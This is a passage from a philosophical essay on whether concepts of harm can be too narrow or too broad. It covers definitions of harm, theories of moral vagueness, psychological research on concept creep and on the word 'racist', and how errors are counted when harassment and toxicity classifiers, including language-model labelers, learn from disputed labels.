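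Johansson and Risberg's definition fits the cases better than its rivals do. The punch adversely affects the man in the bar even though another punch was coming, and the second-best clubs do not adversely affect Robin. But the definition achieves this partly by relying on "adversely affects", a phrase nearly as hard to apply as "harm". Johansson and Risberg say it is unclear whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs, and equally unclear whether he adversely affects Robin's well-being. They count this as a virtue. It probably is one in an analysis of the concept, but it would not help a judge decide whether Batman harmed Robin.

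### Agreement about cases

Counterexamples work only if people agree about them. The broken nose is a problem for the counterfactual account because its own defenders think the first attacker harmed his victim, and they add conditions to their definition until it covers his attack. They would have no reason to do that if harm were whatever each philosopher's definition covers. So the failure of the definitions is only weak evidence that harm has no boundary. People can recognise harm without being able to define it, much as they could recognise water before anyone knew what it was made of.

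In the golf clubs case, by contrast, Bradley and Duncan Purves think that Batman's decision is harmless, while Feit and Hanna think that it harms Robin. Each view has some support, since nobody took anything from Robin, but he could easily have been better off.

A similar disagreement arises over a more consequential question, whether creating people can harm them. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe Jimmy, whose life is worth living despite a painful, incurable condition that he could not have been born without. On the counterfactual account, his parents did not harm him on balance by having him. On Shiffrin's account, they did harm him, and he may deserve compensation. Gardner (2014) rejects the non-comparative account but argues that we can still hope to use harm to explain what is wrong with creating people like Jimmy. David Boonin denies that creating a person can harm that person.

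A realist should treat the two sorts of case differently. A definition that leaves out the broken nose is too narrow, and nearly everybody in the debate agrees. If a definition leaves out Jimmy or Robin, the realist may believe that there is a fact about whether it is too narrow, but she can't prove it by appealing to agreement about cases. She might also say that there is no fact. Philosophers have worked out what that could mean mostly by thinking about vagueness. Vagueness differs from contestedness because it involves cases that are unclear even to people who agree on what matters.

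### Three theories of moral vagueness

In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu recalls Socrates' claim in Plato's *Republic* that the just man and the unjust man differ by exactly 729 in pleasure and pain. Few people expect such precision in ethics. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty asks whether there is a particular millisecond at which a developing human being acquires a higher moral status than a cat.

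Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives a more everyday example. A father is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a park. It would be fine for him to look away for one second but wrong to look away for five minutes. Nobody can say at which second looking away becomes wrong, and there are three main explanations for why.

The first view, which philosophers call epistemicism, is that there is an exact second and we can't find out which it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view of vague words, says we can't find out because of how usage fixes meaning. Suppose "bald" means having fewer than 3,832 hairs. If people had used the word slightly differently, it would have meant fewer than 3,831, and nobody could have noticed the difference. So anyone who guessed the right number would be right only by luck.

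On the second, the indeterminacy is in our language, because people have only partly defined "permissible" and could acceptably make it precise in many ways. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

On the third view, the moral facts themselves are unsettled. Schoenfield uses Elizabeth Barnes's test for such vagueness, which is whether it would remain even if we were omniscient and spoke a perfect language. Russ Shafer-Landau had already argued in the 1990s that moral realism does not require every moral question to have a determinate answer, so a realist can accept that the moral facts do not settle some disagreements.

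Schoenfield argues that if there is any moral vagueness at all, a robust realist, who thinks that moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world, has to accept the third explanation. She imagines a couple who agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them complete data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they are relieved to find that every acceptable way of making the word precise permits the abortion. Schoenfield thinks that consulting usage data is the wrong way to settle a moral question, but that it would be a right way if small changes in usage could change what "permissible" refers to. Williamson's explanation also depends on such changes, so she rejects it for moral words too.

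A defender of the second explanation could reply that the data would not help in a truly borderline case, because they would only show that usage leaves the matter open. That is right, but the couple's case was not borderline, since usage turned out to settle it. The objection is that usage should not have been able to settle it.

She could also say that moral words are unusual in keeping their reference when usage shifts a little, perhaps because a few precise moral properties are equally natural and attract the word equally strongly. Schoenfield answers that if no amount of agreement in usage could then make the word precise, even perfect speakers would be unable to avoid the vagueness, which is the third explanation again.

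Many philosophers find unsettled facts harder to accept than unsettled words, and Schoenfield admits that she does not defend unsettled facts. She offers readers who reject them a choice between giving up robust realism and giving up moral vagueness. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, maintains that the recent arguments against a sharp boundary fail. But a sharp boundary is odd for morality in particular, because if nobody could ever discover the exact second, the father could be doing wrong for a reason that he could not have found even by reasoning perfectly. Schoenfield reports that Constantinescu and Dougherty both raise versions of this objection, though she notes that some realists are willing to accept unknowable obligations.

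The three explanations agree about clear cases. Suppose a nursery forbids its staff to look away for longer than *r* seconds, and looking away actually becomes wrong after *c* seconds. The nursery's concept of a careless lapse is too narrow if *r* is greater than *c* and too broad if *r* is less than *c*. Suppose also that every value of *c* from 30 to 40 is a serious candidate.

| Where the vagueness lies | The nursery allows ten minutes | The nursery allows 35 seconds |
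|---|---|---|
| In our knowledge | Too narrow | Too narrow, too broad or exactly right, but nobody can know which |
| In our language | Too narrow | No answer, unless people make the word more precise |
| In the moral facts | Too narrow | No answer, however people use the word |

The nursery needs some number, and it can choose 35 seconds on any of these views. If the boundary is sharp, its choice is probably slightly wrong, but nobody can blame it for that. If the vagueness is in the language, it has made the word more precise for its own purposes. If the vagueness is in the facts, it has drawn a line that the moral facts don't settle, and 33 seconds would be no better.

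### Indeterminacy between definitions

The golf clubs case is not borderline in the way that 35 seconds is, because no series of small steps leads up to it. But a realist could adapt the second explanation and say that "harm" is undecided between the rival definitions, as "abuse" might be between lasting damage and the deliberate use of pain. An ordinary assault with no second attacker would then definitely be harm, because every definition includes it. Whether the golf clubs case is harm would be indeterminate.

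The table of cases shows why this does not work with the current definitions. The broken nose is not a harm on the counterfactual account, so whether it is a harm would also be indeterminate, and no one in the debate believes that. The candidates would have to be definitions that already agree about the nose and differ only about cases like Robin's and Jimmy's. If philosophers find several such definitions, and none fits the agreed cases better than the others, the realist will have good reason to say that the boundary of harm is partly indeterminate. She should then stop calling a use of the word too narrow in cases where those definitions differ.

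Schoenfield's anthropologist is also more useful here than in the couple's case. Suppose she tells Batman and Robin that English speakers overwhelmingly deny that keeping the clubs was a harm. Batman and Robin could reasonably let that settle what to call it, and Robin could still argue that Batman should have given him the clubs. A realist would have more to object to if English speakers stopped saying that the first attacker harmed the man in the bar. They might only be using the word differently. But if they also thought that the attacker owed the man nothing for his nose, they would be making a moral mistake, however they used the word.

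## Bullying, trauma and racism: the charge that a concept has become too broad

English speakers now apply several harm words to things their grandparents would have called rude, sad or unlucky. A woman whose colleagues go to lunch without her one day may tell her manager that they have bullied her. In 1975 she would probably have called them unfriendly. Critics on both the left and the right complain that such concepts have become too broad. Psychologists have tried to find out how much the concepts have broadened, but a concept can broaden without anyone making a mistake, as the concept of rape did when judges stopped exempting husbands.

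### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam named this growth "concept creep" in 2016 and described six examples: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) distinguish horizontal creep, in which people apply a concept to new kinds of cases, from vertical creep, in which they apply it to milder ones.

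In the 1970s researchers defined bullying as aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. They later extended the word horizontally to adults at work, to shunning as well as intimidation, and to messages sent online. They extended it vertically to unintentional acts, single acts, and acts against someone of equal or higher rank. The woman's complaint about lunch depends on both changes, because her colleagues are adults who left her out rather than threatening her, and they did it once.

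"Trauma" originally meant a bodily wound. In 1980 the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, applied it to the mind but required an event outside the range of usual human experience. The 1994 edition dropped that requirement and counted learning that a close relative had been seriously hurt as a traumatic event. The 2013 edition tightened the definition a little, so that news of a relative's death now qualifies only if the death was violent or accidental. In everyday speech, people also call a bad break-up traumatic, though it doesn't meet the definition in any of these editions.

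Haslam suggested several causes, including a growing sensitivity to suffering and a liberal moral agenda. He also thought the decline of violence in Western countries might have contributed. As violent bigotry became less common, for example, psychologists began to study subtler forms of prejudice. He thought that calling neglect "abuse" helps people see it as a problem that needs a remedy, but that broad concepts may also trivialise severe harms and divide the world into victims and villains.

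The term "concept creep" is not in itself a criticism. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular accounts of our growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the left, is that we are noticing harm that people used to ignore. The other, often associated with the right, is that we are becoming fragile and aggrieved. People who disagree about which account is right could still agree about every change in how we use words such as "bullying" and "trauma".

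### How psychologists have measured it

Most measurements rely on large collections of text. One team searched about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 and found that "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" had all become relatively more frequent. The team also used a computer to estimate how broad each concept was in different decades.

One common way of doing this is to represent the words surrounding each use as a vector (a list of numbers), so that uses in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors for two uses *i* and *j*, the word's breadth *B* in a given decade is

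*B* = the average of 1 − cos θᵢⱼ over all pairs of uses.

*B* is zero if every use has the same context, and it rises as the contexts vary more. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), studies of this general kind found that addiction, bullying and trauma have broadened within academic psychology. "Addiction", for instance, used to appear mostly near the names of drugs and now often appears near words such as "gaming". Haslam and colleagues report that trauma and addiction broadened somewhat less strikingly in general American writing.

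These figures measure the variety of contexts in which a word appears, which is not quite the same as the extension of a concept. If researchers who have always studied bullying in schools begin to study it in offices, they will write "bullying" near "manager" and "salary", and *B* will rise. They may have changed their concept, or it may always have covered offices and they have only now looked there.

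Vertical creep is harder to detect. Researchers usually look for it by rating the emotional intensity of the words that appear near a term and checking whether they have become milder over time. The results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma are mixed. The 2023 study *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* tested the popular idea that people now use these two words for ordinary worry and sadness. That idea predicts milder nearby words, but the study found that the words near both terms had become more severe, possibly because people increasingly discuss anxiety and depression as illnesses.

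Psychiatric diagnostic criteria have not generally loosened either. A meta-analysis combined studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, from 1980 to 2013. More people qualified under later editions for some conditions, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but there was no general trend. The manual's reach may have grown mainly because its editors added new disorders, which is horizontal creep.

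Other psychologists use questionnaires to compare people living now, asking how far they agree that marginal cases are examples of bullying, trauma, prejudice or mental disorder. People who have a broad concept of one tend to have broad concepts of the others. Haslam and colleagues report that broad concepts are more common among women, liberals, and people who are empathic or easily upset. These studies found no link with age, which counts against the view that oversensitive young people are responsible for the trend.

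Someone could accept all these findings and still wonder whether the woman's colleagues bullied her. The questionnaires show that empathic liberals are more likely to say they did, but not whether empathy helps them notice real bullying or makes them imagine it.

### What happens when instances become rare

Experiments reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) gave some support to Haslam's suggestion that harm concepts grow as harm declines. Harvard students judged a long series of items, deciding whether a dot was blue, whether a computer-generated face was a threat, or whether an ethics board should allow a proposed study. The mix of items stayed the same for some students, while for the others blue dots, threatening faces or unethical proposals gradually became rare.

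| Items | Students | Judgments by each student | Blue, threatening or unethical items at first | At the end, if they became rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots from purple to blue | 21 | 1,000 | 50% | 6% |
| Faces from harmless to threatening | 48 | 800 | 50% | 6% |
| Research proposals from ethical to unethical | 84 | 240 | 33% | 4% |

The students' judgments stayed the same when the mix did, but when blue dots became rare, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They also began to see neutral faces as threats and to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one in which researchers would give people a plant that caused itching and tell them that it relieved itching.

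The effect with dots persisted when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common, and when blue dots became rare suddenly rather than gradually. It also persisted when the experimenters asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

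Rarity does not always broaden a concept. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that most earlier studies, mainly of visual search, found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to experiments on body size in which judgments shifted for women's bodies but not for men's. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. It recognised only 61 per cent of the rare items, the opposite error to that of the students in Levari's experiments.

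This probably happens because we judge things partly by comparison with what we have seen recently. After seeing hundreds of purple dots, we see a bluish-purple one as blue. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare items covered a wider range, so that the ambiguous ones kept their relative position.

Levari and colleagues write that the concepts changed when they "should not have". But they say in their supplementary material that questions such as whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable have no "objectively correct" answers. They placed the proposals on a scale using ratings from several hundred people online. So the experiments show that the students' threshold moved, but not whether it moved towards or away from the right place.

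Suppose we could score how bad each proposal is from 0 to 10. At first a student rejects proposals that score 7 or more, and by the end she rejects those that score 5 or more. Whether this is an error depends on where unacceptable research really begins, if it begins anywhere:

| Research is really unacceptable from | Her concept of unacceptable research at first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Too narrow | Too narrow, but less so |
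| 6 | Too narrow | Too broad |
| 8 | Too broad | Too broad, and more so |

If the true boundary is at 4, the change was an improvement. She may have approved the itching plant at first only because she had just read about far worse studies. The reversed experiment makes this possibility hard to dismiss. If people who see few bad cases broaden their concepts, people who see many may narrow theirs, and a man who grew up among constant beatings may fail to notice milder cruelty. Anyone who uses Levari's result to discredit today's broad concepts should therefore be equally suspicious of the narrow concepts of more violent times.

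A realist can say that the boundary of unacceptable research stayed where it was and the students' judgments drifted across it. One could also say that the students changed their standard and applied the new one correctly. Levari and colleagues allow that changing a standard can be sensible. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when the yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when there are no more violent crimes. The students' answers would look the same in either case, so we have to decide on other grounds whether "unethical" is more like "ripe" or more like "assault".

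The students trying to win $10 come closest to a demonstrable error, because they had accepted their own earlier answers as the standard and failed to keep to it. A headteacher could make a similar error outside the laboratory. If she counts milder acts as bullying each year, she may conclude that her anti-bullying programme has failed, although the pupils are treating each other much better. She would be wrong about the trend even if her latest concept of bullying is the best she has had.

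### Whether "racist" has changed its meaning

Philosophers and sociologists were making a similar complaint, about "conceptual inflation", long before 2016. The sociologist Robert Miles devoted a chapter of his 1989 book *Racism* to it, objecting that theorists had stretched the word "racism" from certain beliefs to actions and institutions as well. Liao and Hansen (2026), in *Conceptual Inflation*, point out that this complaint combines a descriptive claim, that the meaning of a word varies or has changed, with a normative claim, that this is bad. Someone can accept the descriptive claim and welcome the change.

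The descriptive claim is ambiguous. It may be about what a word applies to (its extension) or how strongly it condemns (its intensity). It may compare the present with the past, or the way some people use a word now with its current ordinary meaning. Liao and Hansen also warn against confusing any of these with how often a word is used. The computer scientist David Rozado showed that words such as "racist" and "sexist" have become much more common in the *New York Times*, and took this as evidence of concept creep. But the phrase "concept creep" has also become much more common since 2016, and nobody infers that its meaning has changed. People may just have become more interested in the subject.

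To test Miles's story, Liao and Hansen looked at every pre-1967 use of "racist" as an adjective in a large collection of American texts. If the word had at first applied only to individuals, uses for institutions should have appeared later and been rarer. They found 21 clear uses for individuals and their attitudes, and 20 for institutions and policies. The earliest clear use for an institution, about "racist courts", dates from 1942, six years before the earliest for a person. The numbers are small and some cases were hard to classify, but they do not support the idea that institutional racism is a recent addition to the word's meaning.

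Hansen and Liao (2024), in *Measuring conceptual inflation*, tested whether "racist" has spread to milder cases by comparing speakers of different ages, on the assumption that older people preserve some of the usage they grew up with. In three studies, they found equivocal evidence that "racist" now covers a slightly wider range of cases and no evidence that the word has lost moral force. The Irish Times' *Are we over-using terms like ‘far-right’, ‘racist’ and ‘fascist’?* (2024) reports Hansen's observation that older people apply "racist" more selectively than people under 30. This could reflect historical change, but people may also become more selective as they age.

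Critics often say that "racist" properly applies only to extreme cases, and that academics and activists use it too loosely. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for example, would reserve it for the "most hateful and vile individuals". In 2023 Liao and Hansen challenged this view of the word's ordinary use by examining how people combine it with other words.

Liao and Hansen's method can be illustrated with "clean" and "dirty". We say "slightly dirty" because any dirt makes a table dirty, and "almost clean" because a table is clean only when it has none. In a collection of nearly two billion words from websites, "slightly racist" appeared 22 times and "almost racist" five times. They concluded that "racist" works like "dirty", so anything even slightly racist is racist.

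They also looked at how people use "except". We say a woman is healthy except for her bad knee, because being healthy means being well in every respect. We do not say she is sick except for her normal blood pressure, because one illness is enough to make her sick. People rarely write "racist except", which suggests that there are several ways of being racist and that any one of them is enough. If this is right, critics who want to keep the word for extreme cases are proposing to change ordinary English rather than defending it.

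The evidence is thin, since 22 and five are small numbers. Even stronger evidence from grammar could show at most that a slightly racist joke is racist, not whether a particular joke is slightly racist or merely tasteless. A person who thinks racism requires ill will can agree that a little ill will is enough and still deny that a thoughtless question about where someone is "really" from is racist.

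### Whether "racism" should be narrow

The philosopher Lawrence Blum made the best-known case for a narrow concept of racism in 2002. He complained that people apply the word to almost anything that goes wrong in matters of race, and to discrimination against groups that are not races. Calling someone a racist is a severe condemnation, and Blum argued that if people use the word for every blunder, it will lose its moral force and honest talk across racial lines will become harder. He preferred a larger vocabulary, in which people could criticize a remark as insensitive or ignorant without calling it racist.

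Tommie Shelby, another philosopher of race, agreed with Blum that ordinary usage was narrower than his own but did not think this settled the matter. He argued that we should choose the concept that best serves the fight against racism, and that Blum had given too little weight to how a broad concept helps the people most vulnerable to racism. But elsewhere Shelby has objected to extending the concept to count Latin Americans in the United States as targets of racism.

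Michael Hardimon even denied that ordinary usage is narrow. He argued that a narrow concept gives too much weight to white people's sensitivities and wrongly leaves out racial indifference and microaggressions (small slights that may be unintentional). He added that if we reserve "racism" for past wrongs, we cannot use it to criticise the present. In a 2024 article, César Cabezas instead set out criteria for good conceptual inflation, which he thinks a broad concept of racism meets.

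Blum's worries about moral force and about honest conversation are partly in tension. If "racist" loses its force as it spreads, a white employee who hears that his remark was racist has less reason to be alarmed and may find the remark easier to discuss. If the word keeps its force, the first worry is unfounded, but the employee may feel that his colleagues have put him in the same category as a segregationist. Hansen and Liao found no loss of force, so the worry about conversation now seems the stronger one. That worry depends on how people react to the word, and philosophers on both sides have mostly guessed at this.

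Hardimon's point about sensitivities can also be reversed. Sparing white people's feelings doesn't make a narrow concept of racism inaccurate, nor does being useful to victims of racism make a broad one accurate. Shelby can accept this, because he is asking which concept we should have. A realist who wants to know what racism is would need a further argument, for instance that indifference to people because of their race is wrong for the same reason as hatred of them.

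### Tasioulas on conceptual overreach

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas made a more general charge in 2021. Schliesser (2023), in *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts*, quotes his definition of "conceptual overreach", in which a concept "absorbs ideas and demands that are foreign to it". Tasioulas's main examples are human rights, the rule of law and democracy. He thinks the rule of law traditionally meant certain formal and procedural requirements that enable people to comply with the law, but that lawyers and international officials have since added so much that it has become a complete political programme. People with different politics then cannot agree to support it, and we lose sight of the particular good that the phrase used to name.

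Schliesser replies that these are textbook examples of essentially contested concepts. Tasioulas needs a pure, original version of the rule of law to call an idea foreign to it, and Schliesser thinks he picks one to suit himself. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, often credited with the classic statement of the rule of law, began from the principle that the state may punish people only for a clear breach of the law, established in the ordinary courts. On that view, the rule of law mainly limits power rather than helping people who want to obey the law. If Dicey's version is the starting point, different additions will look foreign. So the charge of inflation is itself contestable, and making it may only move the argument from politics to the history of words.

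This is a good reply to the word "traditionally", but people can still stretch a concept too far. Tasioulas allows that a concept may legitimately take on new demands, and that several ways of specifying it may be equally acceptable. Gallie also required rival uses to descend from a shared exemplar. If a minister claimed that the rule of law requires free swimming lessons, Dicey's followers and Tasioulas could both tell him that he was no longer talking about the rule of law. Schliesser himself admits that he often sees people use "violence" in ways he thinks are inflated.

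### What makes a concept too broad

For a realist, a concept is too broad if it includes things that lack whatever the word really refers to, regardless of when people began to include them. The philosopher Spencer Case, a critic of concept inflation, gives an example in *The boy who inflated the concept of wolf* (Quillette, 2019). In an unequal society, people use "murder" only for the killing of nobles, until reformers start using it for the unjustified killing of peasants too. Case does not count this as inflation, because the old boundary was arbitrary. The reformers corrected the word by broadening it. They would have made it too broad if they had also called fatal accidents murder.

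The realist therefore has to say what bullying is before she can judge the complaint about lunch. If bullying is the use of power to make someone afraid or ashamed, one missed lunch is probably not bullying, and a concept that includes it is too broad. But if the colleagues planned the lunch to show the woman that she did not belong, the realist may have to count it as bullying, even though it happened only once and nobody in 1975 would have called it that.

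A defender of contestedness can call a concept too broad without qualification only if it includes cases that every reasonable ranking of its features would exclude. A lunch the colleagues arranged in a hurry while the woman was out of the building is presumably such a case. The planned lunch is different because people reasonably disagree about whether repetition or humiliation is central to bullying. A manager who says that calling it bullying stretches the word too far is therefore arguing for her own ranking. She may have good arguments, but she can't support them by showing that the word used to be narrower, since her opponents already know that.

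One can also judge a concept by its effects. In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, Kitsik (2025) defines conceptual inflation as a change that makes it easier to use a term to indicate a problem of a certain kind. The definition does not imply that inflation is bad, or that only progressives do it. Conservatives have arguably inflated "censorship" and "cancelling". Kitsik sets aside the idea that there are deep truths about what really counts as racism or violence, because it gives "intolerably little guidance" on how to find them and does not explain why our language should follow them.

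Critics of concept inflation often say it makes communication harder. If "sexual harassment" covers both threats from an employer and remarks in the street, a listener may not know which a speaker means. Supporters reply that women could not easily complain about the remarks until they had a word for them. Kitsik thinks both sides underestimate how flexible language is, since a speaker can say "harassment in the street" or simply describe what the man did. This seems right about people who already understand the problem, but it doesn't account for people like Carmita Wood, who at first had no words for what the professor had done to her.

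Kitsik argues that many of these disputes are really about collective attention. Once a community accepts that something is sexual harassment or bullying, it tends to give the problem some of its limited money, time and space. Suppose the manager has one afternoon a week for complaints of bullying. If she accepts the complaint about lunch, she may have less time for a clerk whose supervisor screams at him every day. But if she accepts only complaints about screaming, she may never hear about a team that has been excluding one of its members for a year.

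Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness have more favourable attitudes to seeking help, and that narrower concepts partly explain why Asian Americans have less favourable attitudes than white Americans. But *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a hypothesis that broad concepts reinforce themselves. On this hypothesis, high estimates of mental illness lead to awareness campaigns, which encourage people to interpret their troubles as illness and so raise the estimates further. Interpreting troubles this way may also make people suffer more from them. If both effects are real, the same concept of mental illness could be too narrow for people who avoid doctors and too broad for people who worry about every low mood.

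But effects alone do not settle the matter, because someone has to judge which effects are worth having. The manager can't divide her afternoon sensibly unless she knows how bad it is to be screamed at and to be left out. Kitsik accepts that the disputes involve both normative and empirical issues. A realist could then grant that no deep fact fixes the boundary of "bullying" but insist that there is a fact about which of the two employees needs the manager more.

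## Toxicity and harassment classifiers: what counts as an error in a learned concept

A company that runs a large website may receive millions of messages a day, so it uses a classifier to flag the ones that look like harassment. Engineers count the classifier as wrong when its output differs from the label that people gave the message. But the people who label messages also disagree about what counts as harassment, so using their labels as the standard needs a justification.

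### How a classifier learns a category

To train a classifier, a company collects thousands of messages and pays annotators to mark each one as harassment or not. Usually several annotators mark each message, and the majority's verdict becomes the gold label, which engineers treat as correct.

The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which turns the words of a message into a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training consists of changing these numbers, a little at a time, to reduce a penalty. For each message the penalty is

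−log *p* if the gold label is "harassment", and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "not harassment",

so a score of 0.9 costs little if the label is "harassment" and a lot if it isn't. Engineers then choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and the classifier flags every message that scores above it. To test it, they compare its flags with the gold labels of messages they kept out of the training.

None of this requires a definition of harassment. The annotators may have had one, but the formula captures only the features of the messages that predict their labels. If most of the messages they marked contained swear words, the classifier will tend to flag swearing, even if the annotators marked those messages for other reasons.

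Taking a majority vote makes sense if every message has one correct label and annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that there is often no single correct label. The instructions may be unclear, or reasonable people who understand them may still disagree.

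Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *What Majority Labels Hide* that, under majority voting, a comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist. A classifier that agrees with the dissenting annotator then counts as wrong.

Labels also depend on what annotators think the labels will be used for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features described, perhaps because they were thinking about the punishment. Something similar probably happens with harassment. An annotator may agree that a message is insulting and humiliating but hesitate to call it harassment if she thinks the sender will lose his account.

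### One thousand messages

Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 messages. Standard A is strict and counts only threats or sustained abuse as harassment, which covers 60 of the messages. Standard B also counts one-off insults, which adds another 80. The classifier flags the first 60 and the 40 insults that contain swear words.

| Messages | Number | Standard A | Standard B | Classifier |
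|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and sustained abuse | 60 | Harassment | Harassment | Flagged |
| One-off insults with swear words | 40 | Not harassment | Harassment | Flagged |
| One-off insults in polite language | 40 | Not harassment | Harassment | Not flagged |
| Everything else | 860 | Not harassment | Not harassment | Not flagged |

Under A, the classifier has 40 false alarms and no misses, so its concept of harassment is too broad. Under B, it has 40 misses and no false alarms, so its concept is too narrow. It makes no errors on the 920 messages that A and B label the same way, and it is 96 per cent accurate by either standard.

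Engineers don't rely on accuracy alone when harassment is rare, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be 94 per cent accurate under A. They often use the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × (correct flags) / (2 × (correct flags) + false alarms + misses).

The score is 120/160 = 0.75 under A and 200/240 ≈ 0.83 under B. The company could therefore adopt B and advertise a better classifier without having changed it, but the higher score is not evidence that B is right about harassment.

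A realist thinks there is a fact about whether each insult is harassment, or about most of them if she accepts that the boundary is partly indeterminate. The classifier made 40 errors if A is correct and 40 if B is, but the true boundary may match neither. If swearing turns an insult into harassment, the classifier made no errors. If only the polite insults are harassment, perhaps because carefully worded cruelty hurts more, it made 80. Unless the company has reason to trust A or B, a realist can conclude from the test only that the number of errors is between 0 and 80.

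A defender of contestedness might say that A and B are the only reasonable standards. Then she can't say that the classifier was wrong about any particular message, because each of its verdicts is right by A or by B. But she can say that it made 40 errors, because it did by either standard. Her complaint is about the pattern of verdicts. The classifier treats swearing as the difference between harassment and rudeness, and no reasonable party to the dispute does that. The company can answer her only by finding a reasonable standard on which swearing matters that much.

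Stipulating a standard avoids this difficulty. If the company announces that it will use A, the 40 flagged insults are false alarms and the engineers should retrain the classifier to let them through. The choice of A can suit the company's purpose badly, but it can't be false. A is probably the better choice if a flag suspends the sender's account, and B if a flag only lets the recipient hide the message. The company also has to say when it changes standards, because moving from A to B will raise the harassment it reports from 60 messages to 140 even though nobody is behaving any worse. Concept creep can mislead a headteacher about bullying in the same way.

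Real classifiers show the same pattern. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label its comments for sexism. They compared small models trained on such labels with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The F1 scores were fairly close, but the models made different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag comments that most annotators had not labelled sexist, including religious advice about modest dress, while the trained models missed sexism that was only implied. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism reduced its over-flagging but did not eliminate it.

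Someone who thinks advice to women about modest dress is sexist could say that GPT-5.6 Terra was right about those comments and the majority was wrong. The scores can't show that she is wrong, because they measure agreement with the majority's labels.

### What a detailed rulebook achieves

Large language models can apply a written definition without any training on labelled examples, so researchers can change the definition and keep everything else the same. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from a standard safety test under six definitions of each category: four published definitions used by other organisations, a paragraph of Cisco's own, and a long rulebook.

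Changing the definition of "non-violent crime" changed the model's verdict in 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on which two definitions were compared. For hate speech, the verdict changed in only 3 to 20. Berlin and Swanda think this is because hate speech has a tighter boundary. It may also be because the safety test has no category for hate speech, so most of the conversations were probably easy to rule out as hate speech.

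The figures for non-violent crime are weak evidence that the concept is contested. The category could cover anything from copyright infringement to making drugs, and some organisations put certain of these crimes under separate headings. They can do so without disagreeing about whether copyright infringement is unlawful or non-violent. Harassment produced less disagreement than non-violent crime, but people might well argue about some of the difficult cases, such as defaming a politician.

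Cisco's rulebook for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It lists what a conversation must contain to count as harassment, gives worked examples, and excludes cases such as abuse in fiction with no real target and anger directed at the chatbot itself. To test the rulebooks, Berlin and Swanda had several models label real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation showed an intent to harass in about 23 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the short definition of harassment, and in 0.4 of every 1,000 when they used the rulebook, a 57-fold reduction.

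Models also applied the rulebooks more consistently than people did. On the safety test, three annotators using the rulebook for non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models disagreed on 84. For harassment the difference was small, with 43 for the annotators and 38 for the models. The annotators sometimes filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the rulebook excluded these.

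This shows that labels became more consistent, but a label can be consistent and wrong. If a rulebook said that every message sent on a Tuesday is harassment, all the models would agree perfectly. To see exactly what consistency leaves out, let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of conversations that two models get wrong by some standard, *d* the share on which they disagree and *s* the share on which both are wrong. When the models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so

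*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*s*.

The rulebook made *d* very small, which is useful because two models that often disagree can't both be reliable. But we can't learn anything about *s*, the mistakes both models make because they follow the rulebook, by measuring *d*.

Berlin and Swanda claim that their labels are more accurate, and for non-violent crime the rulebook's labels came closest to those of the human annotators. But the annotators were using the same rulebook, so accuracy here means following it correctly. This result will not persuade someone who thinks the rulebook draws the line in the wrong place.

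Cisco's rulebook is a stipulation, and Berlin and Swanda seem to accept this, since they describe placing boundaries as a matter of definition. The stipulation isn't arbitrary, because when Cisco's older documents contradicted each other, for instance on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance is harassment, people debated the question before they wrote a rule. A realist can regard such a debate as an attempt to find out what harassment is, and the rule as a guess that may be wrong. The rulebook would then resemble the British directives of 1972, which made clear what interrogators must not do but did not settle what torture is.

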